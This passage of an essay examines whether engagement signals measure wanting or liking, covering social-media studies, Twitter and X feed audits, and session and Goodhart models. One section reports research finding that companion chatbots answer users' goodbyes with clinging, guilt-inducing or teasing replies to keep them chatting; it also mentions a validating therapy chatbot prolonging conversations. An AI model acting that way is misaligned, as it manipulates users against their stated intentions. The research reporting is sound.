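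Some psychologists use reaction times to get around both problems, on the theory that people respond faster when a task matches an automatic impulse. But File and colleagues cite studies in which smokers had the same implicit wanting scores on these tests after ten or twelve hours without nicotine as they did just after a cigarette. File and colleagues take this as a sign that smoking does not satisfy a heavy smoker's wanting. It could equally mean that the test is insensitive, since wanting is supposed to vary with the state of the body.

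### Four substances and ten habits

File and colleagues tried to improve on earlier questionnaires by asking about willpower. They recruited 749 people through social media and a Hungarian news site and asked which of four substances and ten activities they had overdone in the past year. The activities included gambling, overeating, gaming, shopping, work and social media. For each one they had overdone, participants imagined themselves in a typical situation, with the drink poured or the app at hand. They then rated how they would feel before, during and after, and how much willpower they would need to hold back or stop.

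Across 2,770 reported habits, people with more intense habits said they would need more willpower. For each standard deviation of intensity, the willpower score rose by 0.23 standard deviations before the activity, 0.18 during it and 0.48 afterwards. Liking fell slightly, by 0.09 before and 0.07 during. The pattern was similar for substances and activities, and matches the theory's prediction.

The wording of the question may explain much of the largest of these effects. Participants rated how much willpower they would need to abstain for the next 24 hours, and a weekly drinker would give up almost nothing in that time, while a daily drinker would have to break an evening habit. The willpower a person needs also depends on self-control, not only on wanting. Impulsive participants had somewhat higher scores. File and colleagues suggest that impulsiveness increases wanting, but impulsive people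 might instead find any urge harder to resist.

The study can't show how often wanting and liking separate in ordinary life. Participants rated only habits they thought they had overdone, not habits they were content with. For the analysis linking wanting to overall problems and wellbeing, File and colleagues picked each person's habit with the widest gap between wanting and liking. They surveyed everyone only once, so they could not tell whether heavy use had increased wanting or strong wanting had led to heavy use.

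### Social media in particular

Wadsley and Ihssen (2022), in *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, tested 411 people aged 18 to 30. Participants pressed one key to make an app's logo grow, as if approaching it, and another to make it shrink. They took an average of 666 milliseconds to approach the logos of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat and YouTube, compared with 784 milliseconds for apps such as Maps and Weather, a fairly large difference of about 0.75 standard deviations.

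However, a stronger approach bias did not reliably predict time spent on social media or scores on a scale of problematic use. It went with slightly more frequent checking, explaining 1.6 percent of the variation. Wadsley and Ihssen conclude that the automatic attraction of social media is now common among young adults and that addiction must require something more. The test also can't separate wanting from liking, because people may be quick to approach an app they enjoy. The social media logos may also have been more familiar.

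Questionnaires produced a clearer difference. Four items asked about pleasure from social media and four about urges, such as a strong desire to check it when seeing one's phone. The two scores had a correlation of 0.38, so people who enjoyed social media more tended to want it more, but the link was far from perfect. Wadsley and Ihssen then calculated how much of the variation in social media use could be explained by liking, and how much more could be explained by adding wanting.

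| Self-reported use | Explained by liking alone | Added by wanting |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per day | 5.3% | 2.1% |
| Frequency of checking | 6.0% | 12.9% |
| Problematic use | 5.4% | 12.4% |

Wanting was the better predictor of checking and problematic use, while liking was marginally better at predicting hours of use. If this pattern holds up, a return visit is a stronger sign of wanting than a long session. But the measure of wanting overlaps with the measure of checking, since someone who agrees that they feel a strong desire to check social media has come close to saying that they check it often. It also overlaps with the problem scale, whose criteria include preoccupation and withdrawal.

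About 61 percent of participants believed they used social media too much and 30 percent believed they were addicted, although only 6 percent met the scale's suggested cutoff for addiction.

An earlier paper on the same 411 people makes it harder to call frequent checking joyless. In *The Predictive Utility of Reward-Based Motives*, Wadsley, Covey and Ihssen (2021) asked about ten motives for using social media and grouped the answers into five factors. The strongest predictor of frequent checking was social reward, meaning likes, comparison with others and the fear of missing out, with a standardized coefficient of 0.25. Enjoyment came next at 0.14. Both also predicted problematic use, social reward at 0.35 and enjoyment at 0.18.

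But "enjoyment" covered looking for entertaining content, escaping bad moods and scrolling repetitively to pass the time, so the midnight scroller could score high on it without enjoying anything. It also did not predict hours of use, whereas liking did in the later paper. The two papers used different questions, and the earlier one analyzed people's recollections of their habits before the pandemic, while the later one analyzed their use during it. Because they share a sample, neither is an independent check on the other.

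### From drugs to feeds

Robinson and Berridge's evidence for sensitization without drugs comes mainly from brain scans, in which the reward systems of people with compulsive behaviors react unusually strongly to the relevant cues. But a scan taken after the problem has developed can't show whether the strong reaction came first. That possibility is worth taking seriously because some Parkinson's patients were unusually sensitive to reward before their compulsions began.

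Dopamine medication can bring on compulsive pursuits in Parkinson's patients, including internet use. People can therefore want to go online excessively once a drug has altered their dopamine system, but this doesn't show that going online can alter the system in the same way. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, when wanting and liking differ, the cause is often artificial interference with dopamine, including by addictive drugs. The evidence from social media is too weak to show whether feeds can have a similar effect.

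The separation of wanting from liking is well supported in people for drugs, even though the ratings in some trials don't show it. To show it for feeds and chatbots, researchers would need to measure the same users' wanting and liking repeatedly and find that exposure raised wanting but not liking. The ten-year alcohol study had repeated measurements, but the researchers didn't assign people to drink. A four-week randomized chatbot trial comes closer because the researchers controlled what people were exposed to.

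## What clicks, viewing time and further messages measure

Companies that run feeds and chatbots log what users do. Each logged action is part of a sequence in which a cue appears, such as a thumbnail or a notification, and the user approaches it, by tapping or staying put, and then consumes what it led to. Wanting acts mainly on the approach and liking arises during consumption, so when a signal occurs limits what it can measure.

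| Signal | When it occurs | What it can reflect | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | After the cue, before consumption | Wanting, or an expectation from earlier items | A misleading headline |
| Viewing time | During consumption | Wanting and liking together | The length of the video, an unattended phone |
| Autoplay continuation | Between one item and the next | Wanting that persists | Doing nothing |
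| Reply | After some consumption | A strong reaction of any kind | A wish to correct or insult the author |
| Further message to a chatbot | After one answer, before the next | Wanting, liking or an unfinished task | Politeness, or a poor answer |
| Return visit | Hours or days after the last item | Wanting, or the memory of pleasure | A practical need |
| "Like" button | During or after consumption | Approval, sometimes pleasure | Courtesy to a friend |
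| Survey answer | During or after consumption | Liking or endorsement, depending on the question | The habits of people who answer surveys |

A user clicks on an item before consuming it, so the click cannot measure how much they enjoy it. It can reflect earlier enjoyment, since someone who opens an eleventh video from a cooking channel probably enjoyed some of the first ten. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a cue with a learned value of 30 and a state factor κ of 1 has the same pull as one with a learned value of 10 and a κ of 3. A click therefore doesn't show whether the user has good reason to expect enjoyment or has come to want such videos far more than they enjoy them.

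In feeds where videos start automatically, people may watch without clicking. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) calls the click rate a misleading proxy for satisfaction in such feeds, which is one reason companies predict viewing time instead.

Viewing time overlaps with consumption, so it can reflect liking, but many other things affect it too. Someone who gives up halfway through a one-minute video logs more time (30 seconds) than someone who watches a ten-second video twice (20 seconds). *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) lists methods for removing the effect of video length, and another for subtracting the time that passes before users realize they aren't interested. In the data behind *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), 21 percent of interactions had no viewing time, and some lasted longer than the video. Even correcting for all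 of this perfectly wouldn't separate wanting from liking, which were also mixed together in the rats' licking of sugar water.

When the next video starts automatically, a user who does nothing counts as continuing. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model of session length focuses on this moment, and they use "moreishness" for the chance that an item leads the user into the next one without deliberation. What a site offers next also matters. An experiment on *WatchLens* (2026), a research platform for video recommendation, compared suggestions from the category of the current video with suggestions spread evenly over five categories. People stayed longer with the similar suggestions on all four measures, with the largest increase in total viewing time per session. They may have enjoyed the similar videos more, or may just have had less reason to stop and choose.

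A return visit comes long enough after the last item that memory plays a part. The user may remember enjoying the app, a notification may have triggered a craving, or they may need to check a train time. Even so, going by Wadsley and Ihssen's survey, return visits are a better sign of wanting than long sessions.

Pressing the "like" button is not the same as liking in the technical sense. People press it to congratulate a friend on a post they barely read, and don't press it on videos they enjoy but would be embarrassed to be seen enjoying. Replies are even more ambiguous, because an insult and a thank-you each count as one reply. A further message to a chatbot may come from someone who is enjoying the conversation, someone who can't stop, or someone who needs a detail the chatbot left out, such as the oven temperature for a recipe.

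Platforms can ask users directly whether they liked something. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a one-tap question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", which appears once the user has watched seven seconds or half of the video. Fewer than 2 percent of users respond. Those who swipe away sooner never see the question, so the answers leave out many of the videos that people disliked at once. The wording also affects what the answers measure. A question about satisfaction comes close to measuring liking, whereas "do you want to see more posts like this?" prompts people to say what they endorse.

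Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that logs overrepresent fast, emotional reactions. Such reactions are frequent and similar from person to person, so they are easier to predict than considered judgments, and a model trained to predict accurately will rely on them. This is a good reason to expect a gap between what people do and what they would endorse, but a weaker reason to expect one between wanting and liking, because a sign of liking, such as laughing at a joke, is as quick as wanting another.

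### Game logs as a measure of wanting

Some researchers have treated behavioral logs as a direct measure of incentive salience. In *From Theory to Behaviour*, Bonometti, Ringer and colleagues (2020) used records from 3.24 million players across six Square Enix games. The records covered session length, active playing time, the gap before the next session, and the number and variety of the player's actions. The researchers trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary from one session to the next, to predict how much each person would play in future. They took this summary to represent the salience that the player attached to the game. They also used "attributed salience" and "level of engagement" interchangeably, arguing that the two do not differ from a behavioral point of view.

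In *Approximating the Manifold Structure of Attributed Incentive Salience*, Bonometti, Ruiz and colleagues (2021) explain that they studied wanting rather than liking because liking is difficult to measure outside a laboratory. Wanting shows in how often and how much an individual interacts with something, which logs record well.

They started with Zhang and colleagues' formula, which requires a value for the reward the player experienced. Game logs do not contain that value, so they inferred it from how intensely people played, reasoning that people do more of what rewards them. But logs can look the same whether a player's pleasure has grown or only their wanting has, so this method cannot find a gap between wanting and pleasure even where one exists. The network did predict future play more accurately than simpler methods, which is evidence of a persistent tendency to play, whatever its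 source.

In one of the games, Bonometti and colleagues sorted players into four groups. One group had long, intense sessions, and the model predicted that they would return only slightly more often than average. Another group played very often but briefly, with little activity, and the model predicted that they would return far more often than average. Playing for a long time and playing often are evidently different habits, which fits Wadsley and Ihssen's result. A company that combines duration and frequency into a single engagement score loses this distinction.

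### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

Field studies have compared what ranking by engagement selects with what users say they want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter in February 2023. At the time, its algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The researchers recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each user, while an overlay hid them from view. They also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed.

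Participants then read both sets of tweets in random order. For each tweet, they said what emotions its author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
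| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Stated preference for such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments had already found that people spend more time on the platform when tweets are ranked by engagement than when they are shown chronologically. Yet the algorithm's tweets scored only slightly higher than the chronological ones overall, and its political tweets scored lower. They should have scored much higher if the extra time reflected what people want to see. The algorithm's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, and they left readers thinking somewhat worse of those opponents.

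The question about tweets "like" this one measures a stated preference rather than pleasure. A person might enjoy a spiteful joke and still not want a feed full of them. The ratings of emotion come closer to measuring liking. Readers felt angrier, sadder and more anxious after the algorithm's tweets, but also happier, by 0.12 standard deviations. Because platforms test their rankings for whether people come back, Milli and colleagues had expected happiness to rise and the three negative emotions to fall.

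The researchers also used the answers to simulate a feed, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of roughly twenty. This feed was less angry, less partisan and happier than the algorithm's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore leave them in more of an echo chamber than ranking by engagement does.

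The simulation drew on a limited pool of tweets, though. Engagement-based ranking had picked about half of them, so civil posts from the other side may have been scarce. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and each audit was a snapshot, so it cannot show how either kind of feed would change people, or what they post, over time.

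### Replies and stated values on X

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a larger mismatch after Twitter had become X. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm*, they asked 715 American users about their values in September and October 2024, using a standard list of 19 that includes caring, tradition and societal security. A browser extension collected each person's For You feed, which the algorithm ranks, and Following feed, which holds posts from accounts the person chose. A language model then rated which values each post expressed.

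The researchers compared the order of each user's own values with the order of the values in the posts. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse. The average correlation was 0.302 for posts from followed accounts and −0.150 for the values that the algorithm promoted among those posts. People chose accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm slightly favored posts expressing values they ranked lower. It promoted posts about tradition, security and following rules, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and nature.

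The mismatch was much stronger for Democrats, at −0.229, than for Republicans, at −0.041. In a replication, the Republican figure was slightly positive. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), a separate audit, used AI agents in place of human users on X. It found that the For You feed showed left-leaning users 80.3 percent more toxic content than the chronological feed did, but found no significant difference for right-leaning users.

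Epstein and colleagues looked for the cause in what people do with posts:

| Action | Correlation with Democrats' values | Correlation with Republicans' values |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| "Like" button | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Replying | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People liked and reposted posts that fit their values, but their replies did not follow this pattern. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of these actions, but according to code the company published in 2023, its algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The researchers suggest a feedback loop in which Democrats reply to posts they object to, the algorithm learns to show them more such posts, and they reply again.

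They did not test this loop causally, and they had little data on individual behavior. They recorded 961 actions by 149 people, which implies only about 65 replies. Better support comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who told users after the study appeared that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger to attract reactions. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had since raised the predictor's weight fifteenfold for friends' posts, which had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If so, much of the problem came from how X used one signal, and the 2024 figures may no longer describe the feed.

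Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, says in Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* that people engage sometimes out of agreement and sometimes out of anger, and that platforms take both as a desire for more. The article's summary of the study is less accurate. It says people engage more with content they disagree with, but the paper's numbers do not support that for likes or reposts.

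A user's feed also depends on how other users react. Participants in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, pointed out that highly opinionated people interact the most and so have the most influence on what rises to the top. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues let people choose how much weight their feeds gave to different values, and the resulting feeds differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement.

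### Messages sent after a goodbye

People sometimes tell a chatbot that they are leaving, so researchers can compare what users say they intend to do with what they do next. Viewing logs don't record such intentions. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found goodbyes in 12 to 23 percent of conversations in three sets of chatbot logs, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

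They then tested how six companion apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of a short chat, the researchers sent a stock goodbye, and they repeated this 200 times per app. Five of the apps tried to keep the user from leaving in 37.4 percent of cases on average, ranging from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. The difference suggests that companies may have trained or instructed their chatbots to discourage users from leaving, but the audit cannot confirm this.

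To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered in one of six ways, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's answer to the goodbye | Further messages (average) | Further seconds (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Wished the person a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 |
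| Hinted at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Pretended to grab the person's arm and refused | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complained of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Protested that it was too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Pleaded that it needed the person | 0.93 | 42 |

The paper describes the largest effect as up to 14-fold. On average, the hint group sent nearly 16 times as many messages as the control group, but spent only about six times as many seconds. The message ratio is high largely because most of the control group wrote nothing more.

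Participants were also told to say goodbye after 15 minutes, so some may have been happy to keep chatting. And the hint practically requires an answer, since few people leave when someone has just said they have one more thing to say.

Afterwards, participants rated how they had felt when they read Jessie's answer. Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words after all five clinging replies, but not the extra time, perhaps because angry people replied quickly and left. Curiosity helped to explain the extra messages, words and time after the hint. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of these increases. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but hardly changed enjoyment. The result was the same whether people had chatted for five minutes beforehand or fifteen.

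This result resembles wanting without liking but doesn't establish it. The questions about enjoyment asked whether continuing would be fun, pleasant or enjoyable, so they measured expected pleasure, not how much people liked the messages they went on to read. Expected enjoyment and curiosity were also closely correlated (0.74), so curious people generally expected to enjoy continuing.

Curiosity doesn't account for much of the effect either. In the second experiment, measured curiosity accounted for about 0.3 of an added message, whereas the same hint had added more than three messages in the first. Politeness may explain some of the rest. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a clinging reply. About 43 percent of the people responded politely, and three-quarters said again that they were leaving. In an engagement log, each repeated goodbye would count as a further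 message.

In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and imagined that it had happened to them. The pleading and the pretended grab made them much more inclined to give up the app. The hint, which had kept people longest, did not, although they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company watching for lost users might therefore never notice a problem with the hint.

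### Enjoyment, anger and curiosity

Engagement probably tracks pleasure reasonably well most of the time. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations for what people actually wanted with recommendations for what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. In this study, people's choices were a good guide to what they liked but not to what they endorsed, much as a smoker can enjoy a cigarette and still want to quit.

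Field studies also suggest that engagement contains useful information about what people like. On X, likes and reposts fit people's values, and the tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected made readers a little happier as well as angrier. Milli and colleagues also cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that adding survey answers to a ranking can improve user retention. If showing people what they say they value brings them back, return visits must partly reflect satisfaction.

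When engagement is a poor measure of what people endorse, craving may not be the reason. Someone who argues with a stranger's post is probably angry, and anger can drive a reply without any reward. The argument could be described as the reward and the provocative post as its cue, but none of these studies tested that description. Replies are strong evidence that logs don't measure what people endorse, but much weaker evidence that logs measure incentive salience in particular.

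Curiosity resembles wanting more closely. Jessie's hint worked much as a cue does, making people keen to see the next message without making them expect to enjoy it more. But curiosity about a particular thing normally ends once the person finds it out, and someone who has learned that the promised revelation is always trivial should stop asking. If the hint instead produced incentive sensitization, the tenth hint would make people keener than the first, even if they knew that nothing worth hearing would follow. Researchers couldn't distinguish the two from a single goodbye, but they could from a log of the same person's goodbyes over several weeks, with a rating of each revelation.

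## When choosing content for engagement makes users worse off

Suppose a company could measure exactly how much each user wants each video, with no accidental clicks or unattended phones in the data. If it always showed the most wanted videos, it would still tend to choose ones that people want more than they like. A video can rank highly because people like it a lot or because they want it much more than they like it, and for most videos at the top, both are partly true.

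### Picking the most wanted items

A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Treat the wanting for a video as the liking for it plus an excess, measured on the same scale. Assume that liking and excess each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and are independent, so that a video's enjoyability gives no clue to its excess. If a video is wanted far more than average, the expected share of excess in that difference is:

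share of excess = var(excess) / (var(liking) + var(excess))

Here var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies what happens when engineers train language models on imperfect scores. It derives the same formula for a true reward plus random noise.

If liking and excess vary equally, the excess's share is half. If the excess has twice the standard deviation of liking, its variance is four times as large and its share is 80 percent.

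If a user's liking for a hundred videos has a standard deviation of 10 points, the video they like most will be, on average, about 25 points above the mean. The video they want most will be only about 18 points above the mean in liking if the excess of wanting over liking also has a standard deviation of 10, and about 11 points above if the excess has a standard deviation of 20. In the second case, the user still does better than with a random video, but gets less than half of the extra pleasure available.

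On these assumptions, ranking by wanting makes a feed less enjoyable than it could be, but never less enjoyable than a random one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* similarly concludes from its formula that the true reward should keep rising with the score. In its experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell, so independent normal noise could not have been the only difference between the score and the true reward. It may not be the only difference between wanting and liking in feeds either.

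Excess and liking may not be independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied the old warning that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They add the covariance c, which is negative if the less enjoyable videos tend to have more excess. The share of liking then becomes:

share of liking = (var(liking) + c) / (var(liking) + var(excess) + 2c)

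They prove that liking still rises with wanting as long as liking varies more than the excess of wanting over liking. If the excess varies more, a strong enough negative correlation between it and liking reverses the result. For example, when the excess has twice the standard deviation of liking, the most wanted videos are less enjoyable than average if the correlation is below −0.5. This might happen in a feed of infuriating political posts, but probably not in a feed of cooking videos.

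Extreme values may also be more common than the bell curve allows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the excess is independent of liking but has a much heavier tail, the expected liking of the very most wanted items is only average, because an enormous excess puts them at the top regardless of how much they are liked. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worse case, in which the largest excesses go with the least liking and expected liking falls to its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) suggests that feedback between recommender systems and their users might produce heavy tails. These are results about distributions, and none of the papers measured how excess wanting is distributed in a real feed.

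### Sessions that go on too long

For someone scrolling through videos at midnight, the problem is less any one video than the length of the session. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a whole session and compares the user to a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without meaning to. The host sees the nearly empty bowl and has to decide whether to refill it.

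In the model, two systems control the user's behavior. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 is deliberate and considers whether staying is worthwhile. Four numbers describe the situation:

- Moreishness, p, is, as before, the chance of going on to the next item without deliberating.
- Span, q, is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested in more.
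- Value, v, is what an average item is worth to system 2 while that interest lasts.
- The outside option, W, is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes.

A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1−q) items on average, and each one brings a net gain of v − W. In the second phase, system 2 has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1. This phase lasts p/(1−p) items on average, and each one costs W, because the user gains nothing and could have been doing something else. Adding the phases gives:

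expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

expected utility = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. If the expected utility is negative, the user doesn't open it, and both length and utility are zero.

Suppose an item is worth 2, the outside option is worth 1, and the span is 0.75. The first phase then lasts four items on average and gives the user a gain of 4, regardless of moreishness.

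| Moreishness | Expected items | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (13 if the user came) | 0 (−5 if the user came) |

As the content becomes more moreish, sessions get longer and the user gets less out of them. Engagement peaks at a moreishness of 0.8, where the user gains nothing from visiting, and just above that the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues liken this user to people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users.

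Content that is hard to put down may also be better, so moreishness is not always bad. Suppose each step up in moreishness raises an item's value by the same amount, so that p = z and v = 2 + z.

| z | Value per item | Expected items | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 2.75 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 0.88 | 2.88 | 11.3 | 0.2 |

As a company raises z to increase engagement, its users' utility rises until z = 0.5. Utility then falls, returning to its starting level at z = 0.75. Beyond that, users are worse off than when the company started. Engagement is highest just above z = 0.88, where utility reaches zero.

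Utility in this model is not the same as liking. Items in the second phase add no utility, even if the user enjoys them, because system 2 would already have stopped. The smoker who enjoys cigarettes but would rather not crave them could be in this phase, and so could the person who keeps scrolling while bored. The model therefore describes acting against one's own judgment better than it describes wanting without pleasure.

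### Why a well-meaning company gets it wrong

The usual explanation for regretted scrolling is commercial. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) notes that most platforms' revenue comes from advertising, which gives them a reason to favor whatever keeps people on the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately leave this motive out by modeling a company that cares only about its users' welfare but observes only how long they stay.

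Such a company might test two feeds on different groups of users and find that sessions average five items with the first and eight with the second. If moreishness were zero, it could reasonably conclude that the second group was getting more out of its feed. But in the last table, going from five items to eight lowers utility from 5 to 3.2, so the company would make users worse off by choosing the second feed, even though it was trying to help them. A volunteer who wrote a browser plugin to reorder the feed would make the same mistake if engagement were the only data it used.

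Better session data would not solve this. An average session of eight items can come from a moreishness of 0.8 and a span of 0.75, or from a moreishness of 0 and a span of 0.875. If items are worth 2, the first pair gives a utility of 0 and the second gives a utility of 8. Looking at every session instead of the average would not help either, because swapping the values of moreishness and span leaves every possible session length exactly as likely as before. If items are worth 3, a span of 0.75 and a moreishness of 0.5 give a utility of 7, but swapping the two values gives a utility of 1.

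The number of visitors is more informative. If some users stop coming while the rest stay longer, the content is probably too moreish. However, this pattern appears only after some people have found the service not worth using.

Long sessions can also be a misleading sign of usefulness when users haven't lost control. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content differs from the most useful, the engaging content is either more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value. A long series of instructional videos has a longer span and a lower value when one short video would have done. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to users who try to steer the algorithm, and gives similar examples for chatbots. A long conversation may suit a student, but an engineer with a quick question wants a short one. A therapy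 chatbot that keeps offering validation may prolong the conversation while delaying progress.

Engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Kleinberg and colleagues calculate how much a user can lose when these conditions hold only approximately. If moreishness never exceeds 0.1, every item's value is within 0.1 of 2, and the best sessions average four items, the loss is at most about 1, out of a utility of roughly 4. A site for looking up train times might meet these conditions, but a feed that mixes friends' news with videos from all over the world almost certainly doesn't, if only because the videos differ so much in value.

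Page design matters as well as content. Each thumbnail a site offers is another chance to engage system 1. If each has a 20 percent chance of doing so, system 2 stays in control 80 percent of the time with one thumbnail, but only 33 percent of the time with five. The number of choices that maximizes engagement therefore tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, though not always, because a wary user may leave sooner if the page is crowded.

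An attempt to change what people see can end up raising engagement. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment on a short-video platform, where a temporary campaign boosted reminder videos recorded by celebrities. The campaign changed what users saw, and their reactions gave the recommender new information. Afterwards, the recommender settled on a different mix of content with higher engagement. The researchers attribute the rise to a better match between content and users, but leave open whether users were better off. By Kleinberg and colleagues' reasoning, the engagement data could not have shown whether they were.

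### What the session model leaves out

In the model, users leave as soon as a service stops being worth their time, which requires them to predict fairly accurately what a visit will do for them. Someone who underestimated the second phase would keep coming at a moreishness of 0.9 and lose 5 on each visit. The abrupt exit therefore depends partly on users predicting accurately.

People may also stay on a platform because everyone else does. UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) reports research on the "rat race" for likes and followers, which brings no collective benefit but tends to make a network larger. In the session model, having all one's friends on the platform would work like a worse outside option, because there is less to do elsewhere. If W falls from 1 to 0.5 in the first example, the user tolerates a moreishness of about 0.92 before quitting, and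 sessions reach 16 items.

The model's most important omission for this subject is sensitization. Its users have two decision systems, but they don't change with repeated visits. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that models of addictive substances also include the effect of past consumption on the user. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) bases a simulator of short-video users on such a theory. If exposure did make people more susceptible, a user's utility could fall from 4 to 0 while the content stayed the same.

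### A simulated world that evolves toward cravings

In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) built a simulation that separates how strongly something attracts an agent from how much good it does the agent, much as Berridge separates wanting from liking. The simulated agent moves around a grid and has five needs, modeled on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy: bodily needs, safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualization. Some squares satisfy a need. Each of these has a salience, which determines how strongly it attracts the agent, and a replenishment rate, which determines how fast it satisfies the need. The agent attends to its most basic unmet need, goes to the most salient source it knows for that need and generally stays there until the need is met.

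Lehman first compared two fixed worlds. In one, the more salient squares also satisfied needs faster. The other had extra squares for belonging that were highly salient but satisfied that need slowly, as a social media feed might for someone who is lonely. In the second world, agents spent more time engaged and met fewer of their needs on average. They spent so long on belonging that their more basic needs ran down again before they could reach esteem or self-actualization.

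He then let an optimization program redesign the squares for belonging. When its target was the number of needs met, it produced squares that were both attractive and satisfying, and engagement rose as a by-product. When its target was engagement, both measures rose at first. Then the program filled the grid with attractive squares that satisfied slowly, because these held the agent longer, and the agent's other needs suffered.

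The second table above shows the same rise and fall, but for a different reason. Kleinberg and colleagues' users stay after they have had enough, while Lehman's agents stay because they are never fully satisfied. Lehman's simulation builds in the weakness that the optimizer exploits, and he calls the results intuitive given the assumptions. His agent always returns to the most salient source, even if that source has served it poorly. People sometimes learn to avoid things that disappoint them, and the more they do, the less a company gains by offering such things.

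### Doing better without driving people away

Recommending only what is good for people can fail because they may not choose it when something more tempting is available. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) illustrates this with one author's first rental DVD, *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long. The author returned it unwatched four months later, and eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

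Their model concerns which item a person picks, not how long they stay. Each option has an enrichment, which is its real value to the person, and a temptation, which is its immediate appeal. People pick the option with the highest weighted average of the two. Here is an invented example in which enrichment counts for 40 percent and temptation for 60 percent:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Weighted average |
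|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | 8 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Good thriller | 6 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Gossip video | 2 | 9 | 6.2 |
| Scrolling in another app | 1 | 7 | 4.6 |

If the site offers only the documentary, the person goes off to scroll in another app and gets an enrichment of 1. If it offers the thriller, they watch it and get 6. If it adds the gossip video, they pick that and get 2. The best recommendation is just tempting enough to beat the alternatives. For a student who should be revising for an exam, the best choice may be to recommend nothing. Anwar and colleagues intend the model for sites like Netflix, where people choose what to watch, more than for feeds where the next post appears automatically.

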